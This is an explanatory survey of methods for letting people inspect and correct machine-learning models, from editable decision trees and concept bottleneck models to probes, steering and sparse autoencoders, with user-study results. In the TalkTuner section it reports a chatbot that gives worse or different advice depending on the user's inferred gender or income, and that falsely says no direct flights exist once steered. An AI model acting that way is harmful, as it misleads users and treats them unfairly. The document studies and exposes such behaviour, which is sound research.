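Experts may also disagree about the right shape for a curve. Seven data scientists tried GAM Changer on a loan model that gave applicants with almost no debt a lower chance of repaying. Five thought this made sense because such applicants have little experience of borrowing. Two of those five raised the curve anyway. One wanted the relationship to run in a single direction, and the other didn't want to punish people for having no debt. A third participant said they would ask finance experts before changing it.

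### Distilling a network into a tree

A neural network has no separate curve for each attribute, but a decision tree can replace the network. A decision tree is a series of tests, such as "Is the patient over 50?", that lead to an answer. To distil a network into a tree, a program records the network's answers to many cases and trains the tree to reproduce them, including the wrong ones. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) lists TREPAN, from 1995, among the early methods for extracting trees from networks.

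Researchers usually measure a tree's faithfulness by how often its answers match the model's, but a tree can match those answers without reaching them in the same way. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) calls agreement between answers external fidelity and distinguishes it from internal fidelity, which concerns how the model reaches its answers.

The tests in such trees can vary from one run of the extraction method to the next. In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) extracted ten trees from a model of diabetes risk and compared the tests at corresponding positions. On average, 52% of the tests were identical when the method used 2,000 samples for each estimate, and 67% when it used 20,000. A user might therefore correct a test that another run would not have produced.

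A stand-in can also match a network's predictions closely and still lose much of its accuracy. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, fitted a linear formula to a network's predictions of medical insurance costs. The formula matched those predictions with an R² of 0.92, where 1 is a perfect fit. Against the actual costs, its R² was only 0.67, compared with 0.87 for the network and 0.78 for a linear formula fitted directly to the costs. Trees fitted to a network's predictions could lose accuracy in the same way, and someone editing such a tree would then start from rules that are less accurate than the network.

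### Turning a user's tree into a network

In *Editable XAI* (XAI stands for explainable AI), Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) built CoExplain, a system that distils a neural network into a decision tree for the user to read and turns a tree that the user has written or edited into an equivalent network. Training can then improve the user's rules through many small adjustments.

Take a tree with two tests for predicting income:

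```
1  At least 14 years of education?
     yes: high income
     no:  go to test 2
2  At least 40 working hours a week?
     yes: high income
     no:  low income
```

The network's first layer has two units for each test, one for "yes" and one for "no". The second layer has a unit for each route through the tree. When a route depends on two conditions, p and q, its unit computes max(0, p + q − 1), which is 1 only if both conditions are 1. The last layer adds up the routes that lead to the same answer and caps the total at 1. For someone with 12 years of education who works 45 hours a week, the calculation is:

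| Unit | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A | education is at least 14 | 0 |
| B | education is below 14 | 1 |
| C | hours are at least 40 | 1 |
| D | hours are below 40 | 0 |
| Route 1 | A | 0 |
| Route 2 | max(0, B + C − 1) | 1 |
| Route 3 | max(0, B + D − 1) | 0 |
| High income | min(1, route 1 + route 2) | 1 |
| Low income | route 3 | 0 |

The network predicts a high income, as the tree does. The thresholds, 14 and 40, are now constants in the first layer.

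In training, a small change in a threshold must produce a small change in the output, which a strict yes-or-no test doesn't allow. CoExplain therefore replaces each test with a smooth curve, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z is the distance from the threshold. Unit A becomes σ(12 − 14), or 0.12, and the final score for a high income is 0.99.

Chen and colleagues call the conversion exact, but it is exact only for the yes-or-no version. Someone with 13 years of education who works 39.5 hours fails both tests, so the tree predicts a low income. The smooth network gives "high" 0.38 and "low" 0.35, so it predicts a high income. Steeper curves would make such disagreements rarer.

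Turning rules into a network is a much older idea. Opitz and Shavlik's *Connectionist Theory Refinement* describes KBANN, a 1994 system that did this with experts' rules and then trained the network. It was good at removing unnecessary rules but worked poorly when experts had left some out, because training couldn't add units. CoExplain includes spare units, with weights of zero, that training can use for new tests.

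### Improving the tree without discarding it

The user can ask CoExplain to improve only the thresholds or the whole structure. When it improves only the thresholds, training changes only the constants in the first layer, so a threshold of 40 hours might become 38. The user can lock any threshold. When it improves the whole structure, training can change every weight. CoExplain then distils the new network into a tree, which may test different attributes or test them in a different order. It shows this tree beside the user's own, with a list of the changes, and the user can accept all or some of them.

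Training tries to minimise a loss with three parts:

L = L_data + λ_b L_behaviour + λ_t L_structure

The first part measures how far the network's predictions are from the correct answers. The second measures how far the new tree's predictions are from those of the user's tree. The third is meant to keep the new tree's structure close to the user's. It uses tree edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and changes needed to turn one tree into the other. The user sets the weights λ_b and λ_t with two sliders.

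Suppose training is choosing between two trees, with these made-up losses:

| | Data | Behaviour | Structure | Total if both λ are 0 | Total if both λ are 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree A | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| Tree B | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

Tree A fits the data better and ranks above Tree B when the user's tree has no weight. When both sliders are at 0.5, Tree B ranks higher because it is closer to the user's tree.

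The third part is hard to compute because an edit count changes in whole steps, so training can't reduce it through small adjustments. CoExplain instead uses a second model that estimates the count from the network's weights. As published, the formula penalises the gap between this estimate and the true count, which rewards accurate estimates rather than low counts. The paper doesn't fully explain how CoExplain keeps the trees similar.

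### The study of 43 students

Chen and colleagues tested CoExplain on 43 university students aged 19 to 30. Fifteen could only read the AI's tree, 14 could edit it by hand, and 14 could edit it with CoExplain's suggestions. Everyone predicted whether a person's income, a house's price and a patient's risk of heart disease were high or low. The first two tasks had five attributes each, and the third had four.

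To create a conflict between the students and the AI, the researchers divided each data set in two, by sex for income and heart disease and by building age for houses. They trained the AI on one part and gave the students a "guideline" tree based on the other. For each task, the students then predicted the AI's answers to 20 cases, first without seeing its tree and then with it.

| Average | Read-only | Manual editing | Assisted editing |
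|---|---|---|---|
| AI's accuracy on its original data | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| AI's accuracy on the guideline data | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |
| Edits between the AI's tree and the guideline tree | 13.74 | 3.13 | 6.64 |
| Students' predictions of the AI: income | 77.1% | 87.5% | 91.9% |
| Students' predictions of the AI: house prices | 61.9% | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| Students' predictions of the AI: heart disease | 74.4% | 92.8% | 93.9% |
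| Editing time (minutes) | (none) | 7.18 | 3.36 |

The students made the predictions in the table with the tree in view. Manual editing lowered the AI's accuracy on its original data by 19 percentage points, and CoExplain's suggestions recovered about half of that loss. The suggestions also cut editing time by 53%.

The main effect of condition was not significant on the guideline data, although the gains there look large. The effect of editing varied between tasks, so the averages are a poor guide to any one task. The direction of the change is unsurprising, because the students had the guideline tree in front of them, and an AI that they edited to resemble it should do better on the data behind the tree and worse on the rest. Outside an experiment, people may not know whether the user's knowledge or the AI's training data is the better guide to the next case.

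The students who could edit were significantly better at predicting the AI than the read-only group, but they were predicting a model that followed rules they had written or approved. One said, "I know the rule well because I created it." The read-only group had to learn a model that someone else had trained on data that conflicted with their guidelines. The study therefore shows that people can predict an AI they have reshaped, which is useful, but it doesn't show that editing helped them understand the original one.

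The distilled trees were very faithful by the usual measure, agreeing with the networks in 97.5% of cases for income, 96.8% for house prices and 96.5% for heart disease. Small differences in agreement had no clear effect on how well people edited. But the trees had at most four levels and the networks only about 150 units. Chen and colleagues say the method can scale, and that a tree with ten levels could correspond to a network of 20,460 units. People would find such a tree much harder to read and correct.

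### Rules, labels and prompts

Chen and colleagues also compared editing with labelling examples. In a simulation of the heart-disease task, a network needed 148 labelled cases to match what students achieved with CoExplain. Labelling them would take about 16 minutes, at an estimated 6.6 seconds each. But the simulation favoured rule editing because the guideline tree supplied the labels, so a short set of rules could describe the target perfectly. Editing also had an advantage in the EluciDebug experiment, where each piece of feedback from people who could correct explanations was worth roughly two from people who could only file messages.

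Many preferences don't fit into short rules. In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024) asked 37 non-programmers to build filters for unwanted YouTube comments. Each person tried labelling examples, writing rules and writing prompts for a language model, with up to 15 minutes for each. Prompts generally produced the best filters, mainly because they caught more unwanted comments. People found rules easiest when they wanted to block a specific topic or event, and labelling examples easiest when they knew what they disliked but couldn't define it.

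All three methods were hard to refine. The prompted filters often stopped improving within five minutes, and some participants started writing rule-like prompts. Newer language models may follow such prompts better, but unlike a decision tree, a prompt still doesn't show its author which test decided a case.

### Rules that make sense to the user

Before designing CoExplain, Chen and colleagues had 14 students write rules for the same three tasks with a simple editor that displayed the rules' accuracy. The guideline trees were more accurate, but most students preferred rules that reflected their own logic. One said that the more she focused on accuracy, the less she used logic. The students were less sure about numbers, such as a normal resting blood pressure, and wanted help with thresholds.

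Their preference is partly reasonable. The asthma pattern helped the pneumonia model fit its data, but a person who rejected it because it made no medical sense would have been right. An odd rule can be a sign that the data contain an artifact of how they were collected.

But a mistaken rule can also make sense to the person who wrote it. Suppose a student wrongly believes that cholesterol matters more than anything else in heart disease and puts it at the top of the tree. CoExplain builds a network to match, and the student can then predict its answers almost perfectly. The student and the AI agree, and the tree is faithful to the network. The penalties for departing from the user's tree preserve this mistake just as they would preserve real expertise. Only the accuracy figure shows that something is wrong, and it won't show this if the data contain the same mistake.

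Seeing the correct answer after each case, as the students did, can help people notice such errors, but it can also lead them to overreact. *Orbit* (2024) describes a "local decision pitfall", in which people who give feedback on a model generalise too much from a single observation. A student who moves an age threshold because of one surprising patient changes the prediction for every other patient whose age is between the old and new thresholds.

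Users can also accept a program's suggestions too easily. The students accepted about 90% of CoExplain's suggested edits. One kept trying to include the age of a house and, after the program rejected it each time, concluded that "maybe I should just follow the AI". Another expected the program's structure to be better because it was more complex. A high acceptance rate may therefore mean that the suggestions are good, or only that users have stopped defending their own rules.

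## Correcting the concepts a neural network uses

A decision tree can test how many hours someone works because its input table already has a column for that. An X-ray contains only pixels, so it has no named features for a person to correct. A concept bottleneck model adds named concepts by splitting the network into two parts. The first part scores concepts such as "bone spur", and the second computes the answer from those scores alone.

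### From pixels to concepts to an answer

*Concept Bottleneck Models* writes the whole model as

ŷ = f(g(x))

Here x is the input, g turns it into k concept scores, and f turns the scores into the answer ŷ. The researchers built two such models. One graded arthritis in 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten concepts that radiologists also rely on. The other identified 200 species in 11,788 bird photographs, using 112 yes-or-no concepts such as wing colour and beak shape.

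Corrections work because the input can affect the answer only through the scores. If a network predicts concepts alongside its answer, changing a concept doesn't change the answer. If f also receives the image, a correction may have only a partial effect, because f can recover the old value from the pixels.

The concepts don't have to cause the outcome being predicted. Swelling doesn't cause arthritis, but if the two usually occur together, correcting the swelling score can still improve the predicted arthritis grade. The edit shows what the model would predict for a swollen knee, not what would happen to the patient if the swelling went down.

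Training requires a label for every concept as well as for the answer, and there are three ways to use them:

- Independent training fits g to predict the concepts from images, and separately fits f to predict the answer from the true concepts.
- Sequential training fits g first, then fits f to g's predictions.
- Joint training fits both parts at once, minimising the error in the answer plus λ times the error in the concepts.

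The choice of training method affects how well the model handles corrections. Suppose g usually gives real bone spurs a score of only 0.6. Under sequential training, f learns to treat 0.6 as a spur and may respond oddly when a radiologist enters a 1. Under independent training, f is trained only on true values, which are what a correct edit supplies. In the X-ray experiment, the independent model was slightly less accurate than the others before any corrections and more accurate once all ten concepts were set to their true values.

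Joint training lets the concepts drift from their names when λ is small. With λ at 0.01, entering the true concept values slightly increased the model's error. (Scores can also carry extra information that their names don't suggest, which is called leakage.)

### One correction, worked through

Suppose a model uses two concepts, c₁ for "bone spur" and c₂ for "narrow joint", to predict severe arthritis. It computes a score and turns it into a probability:

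s = −2 + 3c₁ + c₂

probability = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ)

The model gives the X-ray 0.2 for a bone spur and 0.9 for a narrow joint. A radiologist can see both.

| | Bone spur | Narrow joint | s | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any correction | 0.2 | 0.9 | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| Only "bone spur" corrected | 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.87 |
| Only "narrow joint" corrected | 0.2 | 1 | −0.4 | 0.40 |

Correcting the first concept reverses the prediction, while correcting the second hardly matters.

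In the 2020 experiments, entering the true values of just two concepts cut the typical error in the arthritis grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. For birds, the researchers grouped related concepts, so that one answer about wing colour set every wing-colour score. A large gain required correcting several groups, partly because a program chose them at random. The program also looked up the correct values in the data set, and no radiologist or birdwatcher took part. The researchers said that studies with people were needed to show whether the gains would hold in practice.

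### Choosing which concept to ask about

Checking 112 concepts for every photograph is tedious, so a program can pick the ones worth checking. A simple method is to ask about the concept whose probability is closest to 0.5. In the arthritis example, this method picks "bone spur" (0.2) over "narrow joint" (0.9).

*Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier results in which halving the error took an average of 12 corrections with this method, compared with 43 when a program chose concepts at random. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) tested ways of choosing concepts on independent and joint models and found similar patterns.

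But an uncertain concept may have little effect on the prediction. If the arthritis model had a third concept with a probability of 0.5 and a weight of 0.1, the program would select it first for a person to check, although the person's answer could change the final probability by only about one percentage point. Skirzyński and colleagues therefore ask about the concepts most likely to change the prediction.

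They also count the cost of asking. In one of their tests, a model checks completed Sudoku boards using 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block. A board is valid only if all 27 are correct, so small errors add up quickly. A model that misjudges each concept 1% of the time, independently, will reject about 24% of valid boards. When the model is unsure, it can ask a person to check a row or a block instead of the whole board. The measure of success is

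work saved = share of boards the model decides − average share of concepts a person checks

If the model decides 40% of boards and people check an average of two concepts per board, it saves about 33% of the work.

### Making one correction update related concepts

In the earlier X-ray example, the score for "bone intact" stayed at 0.8 when a doctor corrected "fracture". *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example with a yellow warbler. If a user says the bird's main colour is yellow, a yellow crown should become more likely too.

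A stochastic concept bottleneck model learns how concepts vary together. It expresses each probability p as log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and predicts a covariance for each pair of concepts. This is positive if their scores tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. When a person corrects concept a, the model updates concept b:

new log-odds of b = old log-odds of b + (covariance of a and b / variance of a) × change in a

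The model can't calculate the change in a from a probability of 1, because the log-odds would be infinite. Vandenhirtz and colleagues instead move a in the direction of the correction, as far as the model's 99% confidence region allows. The model uses this change only to update related concepts, and still uses exactly 0 or 1 for the corrected concept when it calculates the answer.

Suppose "fracture" has a variance of 1 and a covariance of −0.8 with "bone intact". The confidence region then allows a change of 2.58 in either direction.

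| Doctor's correction | Change in "fracture" | "Bone intact", log-odds | "Bone intact", probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| (before the correction) | | 1.39 | 0.80 |
| There is no fracture | −2.58 | 3.45 | 0.97 |
| There is a fracture | +2.58 | −0.67 | 0.34 |

Either correction now pushes the second score to the appropriate side of 0.5. With a cruder method that always entered 0.95 for "true", confirming a fracture that the model had already scored at 0.97 would lower that score and make "bone intact" more likely.

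The model has learned only a tendency, so two incompatible concepts can still both score high. The same mechanism can also make a correct score wrong when a case is unusual. For a yellow bird with a black crown, correcting the main colour may wrongly change the crown to yellow. A person's mistakes spread in the same way, and Vandenhirtz and colleagues say that handling users' uncertainty needs more research. They also note that people could edit the covariances directly, which would change the connection for every later image, but they didn't test this.

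In their experiments, stochastic models improved more than standard ones, especially over the first few corrections. Hoffmann and colleagues then found a faster way to get much of the benefit, which is to add covariances to a model that is already trained. This took about 12 minutes for a bird model, compared with two hours or more to train either kind of model from scratch. Switching off the covariances restores the original predictions, which could help if a regulator has already approved the original model.

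Their results also show how much the order of questions matters. These figures are the average accuracy over a whole run of corrections:

| | Random order | Most uncertain first |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 89.3% | 95.5% |
| With covariances added | 90.8% | 96.8% |

Starting by asking about the most uncertain concepts added about six percentage points, while the covariances added one to two. These results come from one data set, whose concepts may be more or less closely related than those in other tasks.

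### Correcting what a concept means

All of these corrections change a score for one image, so they don't help with a model that has learned to call snow "wolf". *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues, 2026) presents models in which people can see and edit what each concept means.

One model cuts an image into parts and compares each part with learned prototypes, which are small example pictures. Each part takes on the concepts of the prototype it most resembles. A table lists every prototype with its picture and its concepts, so "red" means "looks like one of the pictures marked red". If a prototype showing a patch of snow is marked "wolf", a person can relabel it, delete it or add a better example, and the change applies to all later images.

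The model recomputes each prototype's internal code from its picture alone, to keep the prototype from holding information that the picture doesn't show. Correcting one concept in an image can also fix several others, because the model can rule out every prototype that conflicts with the correction. Colamonaco and colleagues report accuracy similar to that of other concept bottleneck models. However, the method needs a reliable way to cut up images, and someone has to look through the prototypes.

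### Edits that use the correct labels

Two papers from 2026 measured how much corrections can improve newer kinds of model. In both, the edits relied on labels that a person looking at a new image may not have.

*Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) replaces the list of concepts with ordinary sentences. A vision-language model writes several captions for an image, and a program removes any class names from them. A separate text classifier then predicts the image's class from the captions alone, so anyone who can edit text can change the representation.

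To test this, the researchers took images from the 20 classes that the classifier most often got wrong in each of three data sets. They added one phrase to every caption, and accuracy rose from 60.6% to 72.8% for flowers, from 62.3% to 75.2% for everyday objects and animals, and from 41.7% to 55.5% for birds.

The researchers added the top-ranked concept for the image's true class to the caption, whether or not it described that image. They had ranked concepts by how much the classifier's score for the right class fell when they deleted the phrase from a caption, so they were adding the phrase that the classifier most strongly associated with the correct answer. The gains of 12 to 14 points show that the classifier responds to edits. But the researchers compared edited captions with unedited ones, so the gains don't show how much difference an irrelevant phrase would have made. A person who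 can't identify a flower also wouldn't know which phrase to add.

Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026) used a stronger control in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*. Their model scores the same concepts for an image and for the name of each possible class, then picks the class whose concepts match best. The researchers raised the score of every concept labelled as present in the image. For the control, they shuffled the labels so that they made the same number of edits, but to the wrong concepts.

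| Accuracy | ImageNet (general images) | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 81.7% | 76.5% |
| Labelled concepts raised | 87.1% | 83.2% |
| Mismatched concepts raised | 81.1% | 53.5% |
| Labelled concepts raised four times as much | 77.3% | 71.7% |
| All scores replaced by the labels | 49.4% | 58.6% |

The control shows that the gain depends on matching the edits to the right concepts. On the bird images, the successful edits corrected 61% of the model's errors but also made 10% of its correct answers wrong.

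Replacing every score with its label did far more harm. The labels were incomplete, and the replacement treated everything unlabelled as absent. In an audit of a sample of high-scoring concepts outside the labelling list, people judged 73% to be present. Replacing the scores also discarded information about how strongly each concept appeared.

The labels have another weakness that the control can't detect. They came from an object detector that searched each image only for concepts associated with its true class, so the labels contain information about the answer. In a separate check on ImageNet, removing all the concepts the detector hadn't searched for was enough to raise accuracy from 81.9% to 86.5%. Much of the gain from the edits could therefore come from this information. Someone describing an unfamiliar bird wouldn't have a list of the concepts associated with its species.

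### What people do with editable concepts

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, tested concept corrections with both experts and lay people. Twelve doctors and trainees with dermatology expertise each classified ten images as melanoma or a harmless growth. The model classified 70% of these images correctly. All twelve participants could edit the model's concepts with sliders, and seven did.

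The experts who made edits were right 78.6% of the time and the others were right 78.0% of the time, which is no real difference in so small a group. The edits generally made the concepts more accurate, but the model's diagnoses didn't become more accurate overall. Only 14 of the 93 edits changed a diagnosis.

In the second study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with a model that read the cards and suggested moves. Some used a model that was 99% accurate in tests, and others used one that was 81% accurate. The researchers compared the players' moves with a standard strategy guide. The table leaves out the groups that also saw heat maps.

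| Moves that matched the guide | More accurate model | Less accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Saw only the suggested move | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Also saw the concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Could edit the concepts but didn't | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| Edited the concepts | 83.8% | 84.3% |

Seeing the concepts improved play significantly (p = 0.042). Players who edited them did not do significantly better than players who could edit but chose not to (p = 0.195). Editing seemed to help only with the less accurate model, which makes sense because it had more mistakes to correct. With only 13 people in each group, these differences are uncertain.

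Many of the edits weren't corrections. Furby and colleagues classified about two-thirds of the blackjack edits and nearly half of the experts' edits as adjustments, such as moving a slider partway or changing the same concept more than once. People often seemed to be testing how the model would respond. This is a reasonable use of an editable concept, but it makes accuracy after an edit a poor measure of whether people can correct the model.

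*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* describes two much larger experiments from 2026, with 705 people in total. Participants sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent in one experiment and told apart two species of sparrow in the other. Each person judged ten items with one of four levels of help, and nobody learned whether their answers were correct. The model used six concepts and got eight of the ten items right.

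| Correct answers | No help | Model's answer | Answer and concepts | Answer and editable concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 76% | 81% | 83% | 83% |
| Sparrows | 73% | 79% | 82% | 83% |

For emails, all three kinds of help improved accuracy by similar amounts. For sparrows, only the versions with concepts were significantly better than no help. People did not do much better with editable concepts than with read-only ones in either experiment. This agrees with the blackjack results, where most of the benefit also came from seeing the concepts.

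Participants edited more accurately with sparrows than with emails. With sparrows, they changed 33% of the concepts that the model had got wrong and 5% of those it had got right, compared with 22% and 9% with emails. If one of the six concepts were wrong, people editing at these rates would make an average of 0.33 good edits and 0.25 bad ones per sparrow, but 0.22 good edits and 0.45 bad ones per email. "Bad" here only means that an edit conflicts with the data set's label, and people often disagree about whether an email applies time pressure. By contrast, the researchers had picked sparrow photographs that clearly showed every feature and had checked the labels by hand.

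Accuracy followed the same pattern. Participants correctly classified 88% of the sparrows for which they made an edit and 79% of the others. For emails, the figures were 82% and 83%. The sparrow result seems to conflict with the dermatology study, where editing made no difference. But the sparrow participants were new to the task and had six clear concepts to switch on or off, while the dermatologists already knew how to make the diagnosis and had sliders for 22 concepts. The 2026 paper also criticises the earlier study's small groups and its use of sliders for yes-or-no facts.

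In both experiments, about a third of the people who could edit never did. Without them, the average for editable concepts in the sparrow task rises to 86%, significantly better than the 79% for people who saw only the model's answer (p = 0.049). But people who choose to edit may be more careful. The researchers argue that this can't be the whole explanation, because leaving out people who never edited made no difference for emails. That argument is only partly convincing, since careful people may have more to gain when the features are easy to see.

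The studies also seem to disagree about trust. In the 2026 experiments, people who edited concepts were less likely than people who saw only the model's answers to rate it as able to outperform a novice, but the other seven ratings showed no such drop. Furby and colleagues found that blackjack players agreed with the model on 87% of the moves for which they edited concepts, compared with 77% of other moves, and warned of excessive trust. But they counted a move as agreement if it matched any suggestion the model made before, during or after the edits. Agreement with its suggestions before the edits was 77%, the same as for other moves. Some players may have come to trust the model more, but others may have adjusted the concepts until it suggested the move they already wanted to make.

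## Reading and changing the activations and weights of a trained network

Most networks, including the language models behind chatbots, lack the named concepts that concept bottleneck models have. If a chatbot answers people differently depending on whether they seem to have a degree, the information about education is somewhere among thousands of unnamed activations. Researchers have to find it before anyone can edit it, and they may mistake something else for it.

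### Probes and steering

A linear probe is a formula that estimates something a person can name, such as a user's education, from a network's activations. Researchers run labelled texts through the network, record the activations and fit one weight to each:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−w·h))

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, and w·h is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. Suppose a network has three activations, and a probe for "has a degree" has the weights (3, −4, 0). If a text produces the activations (0.5, 0.5, 0.9), then w·h is −0.5 and the probability is 0.38.

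Steering changes the activations by adding a multiple of a chosen direction, v:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the change. The direction that raises this probe's reading fastest is its list of weights scaled to length 1, or (0.6, −0.8, 0). When α is 0.4, the activations become (0.74, 0.18, 0.9), w·h rises to 1.5 and the probability rises to 0.82. The rest of the network then runs on the new activations.

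The probe's reading had to rise because the edit moved the activations in the direction the probe measures. But the network may not use that direction to produce its answer. A probe shows only that the information is present, so researchers have to steer the network and compare its answers with and without steering to find out whether the information affects them.

### TalkTuner

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes TalkTuner, a dashboard that reads and changes the activations of the chatbot LLaMa2Chat-13B. It shows people what the chatbot has inferred about their age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, and lets them change those inferences. Anyone who downloads the model can access its activations.

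Training the probes required conversations with users whose attributes were known. Few such conversations existed, so the researchers had language models role-play 13,900. To train the reading probes, they added an unfinished chatbot message, such as "I think the age of this user is", and recorded the activations at the end of that message. To train the control probes, they used the activations at the end of the user's last message.

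To test the probes, the researchers wrote 30 questions for each attribute, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They steered the chatbot towards two opposite values, such as male and female, and asked GPT-4 to match each answer to its value, which it would get right about half the time by guessing.

| | Age | Gender | Education | Socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading probes, accuracy | 98% | 94% | 96% | 97% |
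| Control probes, accuracy | 96% | 91% | 93% | 95% |
| Reading probes, successful steering | 90% | 80% | 87% | 93% |
| Control probes, successful steering | 100% | 93% | 100% | 97% |

TalkTuner uses one direction to read an attribute and another to change it, because the probes that were slightly better at reading an attribute were worse at changing the model's answers. The user still sees a single bar for each attribute.

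The bars appear beside the chat and start at "unknown". As the conversation goes on, each one shows the chatbot's best guess and its confidence as a percentage. The user can click an arrow to pin a value at 0% or 100%, and the chatbot then rewrites its answer.

Nineteen people tried the dashboard, 16 of them students or researchers. Each asked for an outfit for a friend's birthday party, a travel itinerary and an exercise plan. They did one task with an ordinary chat window, one with a dashboard they could only read, and one with a dashboard they could also change. They thought aloud as they worked, filled in questionnaires, and gave interviews afterwards.

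After six turns of conversation, the dashboard was right about age, gender and education 78% of the time on average, well below the reading probes' accuracy on role-played conversations. It was also less accurate for women (58.6% over all turns) than for men (70.4%). However, a reading that was wrong about the user could still accurately show what the chatbot was computing. One man kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the dashboard showed that the chatbot had classed him as a woman, so he could see what needed correcting.

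Most participants liked having the dashboard. On a scale of 1 to 7, they rated their wish to see the chatbot's guesses about them at 6.11 and their wish to use the controls at 6.00. They were significantly more willing to use the dashboard than the plain chat window. Five people were uncomfortable seeing the guesses, and seven worried about privacy. One participant said that if the chatbot was going to make such guesses anyway, she would rather be able to see and adjust them.

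Nearly half the participants discovered biased answers by changing their profiles. When one man planning a ten-day trip to the Maldives set his socioeconomic status to low, the chatbot cut the trip to eight days. Three people got more detailed answers after setting their gender to male. Another participant, a woman, also got better answers with her gender set to male, and she was sad that the settings that gave better answers didn't match her.

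Her edit improved the answer by making the profile false. It left the link between gender and answer quality in place, so the next woman would get the worse answer too. The controls are good for exposing this kind of bias but can only work around it.

The study measured people's opinions and the accuracy of the profiles, but not whether anyone got better advice. The researchers also steered each attribute as if it were independent of the others, so a user who changes "child" to "adult" may find that the education bar still shows a child's level of education.

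### Side effects of steering

Steering can also change statements that shouldn't depend on the user. When Chen and colleagues asked the chatbot about travel to Hawaii, it first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After they set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it said there were no direct flights. The chatbot could reasonably have recommended a cheaper connecting flight, but a passenger's income doesn't affect whether direct flights exist.

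The website *Neuron Persona Library* presents a cruder test, in which each of a language model's 442,368 neurons (the units of the network) was pushed up and then down, and the model was asked "Who are you?" each time. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies (3.9%), the model identified itself as something other than an AI. Another 35,074 (4.0%) were off topic. Gentler pushes would presumably do less damage but might not produce the intended change.

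One remedy is to edit a neuron only when its activation is within a certain range. A neuron might respond to football with values between 2 and 3 and to cricket with values between 5 and 6. Silencing it would affect both sports, while changing only values from 2 to 3 would mostly affect football. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider et al., 2026) found that these edits did substantially less harm to other concepts and to overall performance than silencing the whole neuron.

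Steering in a straight line can also miss its target because some concepts lie on curves. According to Goodfire's *the world inside neural networks*, the months of the year form a loop in a network's activations. If the months lie on a circle with January at (1, 0), April at (0, 1) and July at (−1, 0), steering halfway from January to July leads to (0, 0), which is equally far from every month. A path around the circle would pass through April. Researchers are developing methods that follow such curves.

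### Sparse autoencoders

With a probe, someone has to decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder produces its own list of candidate concepts, called features. It is a second network that rewrites the first one's activations as a sum:

h = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + e

Each feature has a fixed direction, d, and a strength, f, which is zero or positive. The constant b is the same for every input, and e is whatever the sum fails to capture. Training minimises

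L = ‖e‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term makes the sum accurate, and the second keeps most features at zero for each input. Because only a few features are active at once, there can be many more features than activations.

Take the sentence about fishing from a bank, and suppose that it produces just two activations, (2.3, 1.7). The autoencoder has a "riverside" feature with the direction (0.6, 0.8), a "fishing" feature with the direction (1, 0) and a "finance" feature with the direction (0, 1). With b at zero, it writes

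(2.3, 1.7) = 2 × (0.6, 0.8) + 1 × (1, 0) + 0 × (0, 1) + (0.1, 0.1)

A program changes one feature from f to f′ by adding (f′ − f)d to the activations. It leaves everything else unchanged, including the part of the activations that the features don't explain. Suppose a unit in a later layer detects fishing by reading the first activation.

| "Riverside" | Activations | What the later unit reads |
|---|---|---|
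| 2 (before the edit) | (2.3, 1.7) | 2.3 |
| 0 | (1.1, 0.1) | 1.1 |
| 4 | (3.5, 3.3) | 3.5 |

Switching off the "riverside" feature more than halves the signal for fishing, although the "fishing" feature hasn't changed. The two features' directions overlap, so editing one also affects any part of the network that reads the other.

Feature names are another weak point, because a person or a language model adds them after training. On Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, one feature of the model Qwen3-32B has the automated label "the impact, the most, the risks". Another automated label describes it as a detector of common words such as "the" and "is". Someone who turned this feature down to make the model focus less on risk might only change its grammar.

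Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts how enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders faded. A feature that researchers had labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and different teams got different features from the same model. Concepts can also split as the list of features grows. "Riverside" might become one feature for city rivers and another for rivers in flood, so switching off only the first would leave part of the concept in place. According to the AxBench paper, simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders even for steering.

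### Tools for inspecting, steering and editing

*Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) sorts interfaces to a network's internals by whether they let the user inspect, steer or edit the network. Inspecting means reading activations or weights without changing them. Steering means adjusting behaviour along a continuous scale, as TalkTuner does. Editing means making a targeted change, such as switching off a unit or altering a weight.

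GAN Paint lets a user edit pictures by changing the activations of a generative adversarial network, a kind of image generator. Some of the network's units correspond to things such as trees. When the user paints over part of a generated picture, the program turns the matching units up or down in that area so that the network adds or removes trees there. The user never has to see the units.

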